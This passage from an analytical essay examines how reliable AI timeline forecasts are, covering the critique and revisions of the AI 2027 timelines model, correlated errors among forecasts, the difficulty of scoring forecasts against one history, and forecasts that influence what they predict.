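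Revisions give some indirect evidence of how accurate past forecasts were. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation of labour. People with coherent probabilities can't expect to revise them in a particular direction, because they would already have made the change. Each year without AGI should also push the date slightly later. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts were too late, or that forecasters were slow to react to evidence they already had, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right.

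### Structural error in the AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model behind AI 2027 has received unusually close public scrutiny. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending METR's time horizons from 15 minutes at 80% reliability, with a first doubling in 4.5 months. In one version, later doublings also took 4.5 months. In another, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings took

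4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and identified this curve as a central problem. Its effect is clearest in how the model treats disagreement about the requirement. Two of the modellers, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, differed about 80-fold on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs:

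| Horizon needed | Arrival if doublings take equally long | Arrival if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

These figures exclude any help from AI in research, which the model added afterwards. The accelerating curve shrinks a disagreement of 28 months to eight months. Someone who saw only the results might think the date was robust to the requirement, without realizing that the choice of curve had made the requirement matter so little.

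The critique also included a hindcast, in which titotal ran the equation for AI's help with research backwards from 2025. It implied a speed-up of more than 60% since 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated 3% to 30%. In another test, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. They fit almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Monte Carlo simulation can't detect this kind of error, because drawing the inputs thousands of times, with or without correlation, only shows the range of results that one set of equations allows.

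In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the modellers concede important limitations and a few errors but disagree that the model was bad. They report that fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. They also argue that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, which does worse than intuition combined with a model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a third party, also accepts the technical faults but disputes titotal's wider conclusions. One of the faults it accepts is that the curve shown to the public wasn't the one used in the simulations.

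The modellers' point about intuition is reasonable, but their argument holds only if people treat the model's date as a rough guide. A correction moved the published date by more than two years without any new evidence about AI, which shows how much that date depended on details few readers could check.

For the larger revision of December 2025, AI Futures Project breaks down a delay of five years:

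| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |

Of the five years, 0.6 came from updating parameters because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. This is the part most clearly due to checking a prediction against an outcome. Most of the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions.

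The two-year item is partly a correction for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, a one-time doubling of research input speeds up growth only temporarily. With their λ/β ratio of 0.95, efficiency ends up about 1.9 times as high as it would have been. That is a large difference for a forecast, and the modellers hadn't realised they were assuming permanently faster growth.

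The modellers also revised their own forecasts. According to thezvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. By late 2025 it was around 2030. He then wrote that private information would probably lead him to move it earlier in his next revision. The published forecast presumably left this information out, since otherwise it would have moved already.

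Kokotajlo had also said in advance that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept their pace, though he thought it more likely than not that they would slow within a year or two. Epoch AI's capability index was still close to its trend in September 2026, so by his test the evidence since December 2025 has again favoured earlier dates, even though the case for most of the modelling corrections still stands.

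### Few independent checks

Other influential models may contain similar errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce these models' results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. RAND recommends that institutions independent of the AI developers do this routinely, as already happens in climate modelling.

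The few checks people have made changed the forecasts substantially. Corrections to the AI 2027 model moved its median by 27 months, and Epoch AI's correction of DeepMind's scaling law moved a version of the Direct Approach by ten years. Two cases can't establish how common such errors are, and checks that find nothing attract less attention. But titotal checked the AI 2027 model in spare time, which suggests that modest funding would achieve a lot.

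Agreement between forecasts is a poor substitute for these checks. RAND treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it. It also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If n forecasts have errors of the same size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

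n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half, and a hundred are worth less than two. Such errors can persist for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

### One history and many forecasts

Resolved forecasts, like forecasts that agree, can provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a forecaster gives ten statements about AI in 2026 a probability of 80% each, and all ten come true. If the statements are unrelated and the probabilities are right, this happens only 11% of the time, so the forecaster was probably too cautious. If all ten depend entirely on whether the AI boom continues, it happens 80% of the time, and the result is hardly more informative than a single correct forecast.

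Testing a joint distribution is even harder. In the earlier example, three drivers each have a 25% chance of slowing down, because of three independent risks in one model and one shared event in the other. Since each driver has the same probability in both models, scoring the drivers one at a time gives both models the same score, whatever happens.

Scoring the combined outcome does distinguish the two models, but slowly. The independent model gave a 42% probability that no driver would slow down, and the shared-event model gave 75%. Someone who started with even odds and saw no slowdown should now give the shared-event model 64%. Getting above 95% would take six separate histories with no slowdown, and there is only one. A history in which all three drivers slowed would be much more informative, since the two models give it 1.6% and 25%, but that is the kind of bad period forecasters are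 trying to anticipate.

Years or quarters from the same decade aren't independent tests of a forecasting model. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 hindcasts overlap heavily, so many contain the same shocks. To allow for this, they simulated their model many times, repeated every forecast on each simulated dataset, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. AI forecasters could test a joint model in the same way, but with only one boom in the data, models with quite different correlations would probably all pass.

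### Forecasts that change what they predict

Published forecasts can also influence the drivers. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, said his law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The US semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around Moore's law. Transistors and memory chips are among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, so some of the regularity in their data may come from companies trying to meet a forecast.

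A widely read AI forecast can affect several drivers of progress at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent. More money would raise spending on both chips and research, while new rules could slow both. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 persuades governments to restrict training and AGI then arrives in 2040, the forecast will look ten years too early, even if AGI would have arrived by 2030 without the restrictions.

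A forecaster could reduce this problem by publishing two dates, one assuming people react to the forecast and one assuming they ignore it, but only one could be checked against events. The size of the effect is also unknown. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and members of the team gave a talk at OpenAI, but nobody appears to have measured whether the forecast changed anyone's spending or research plans.
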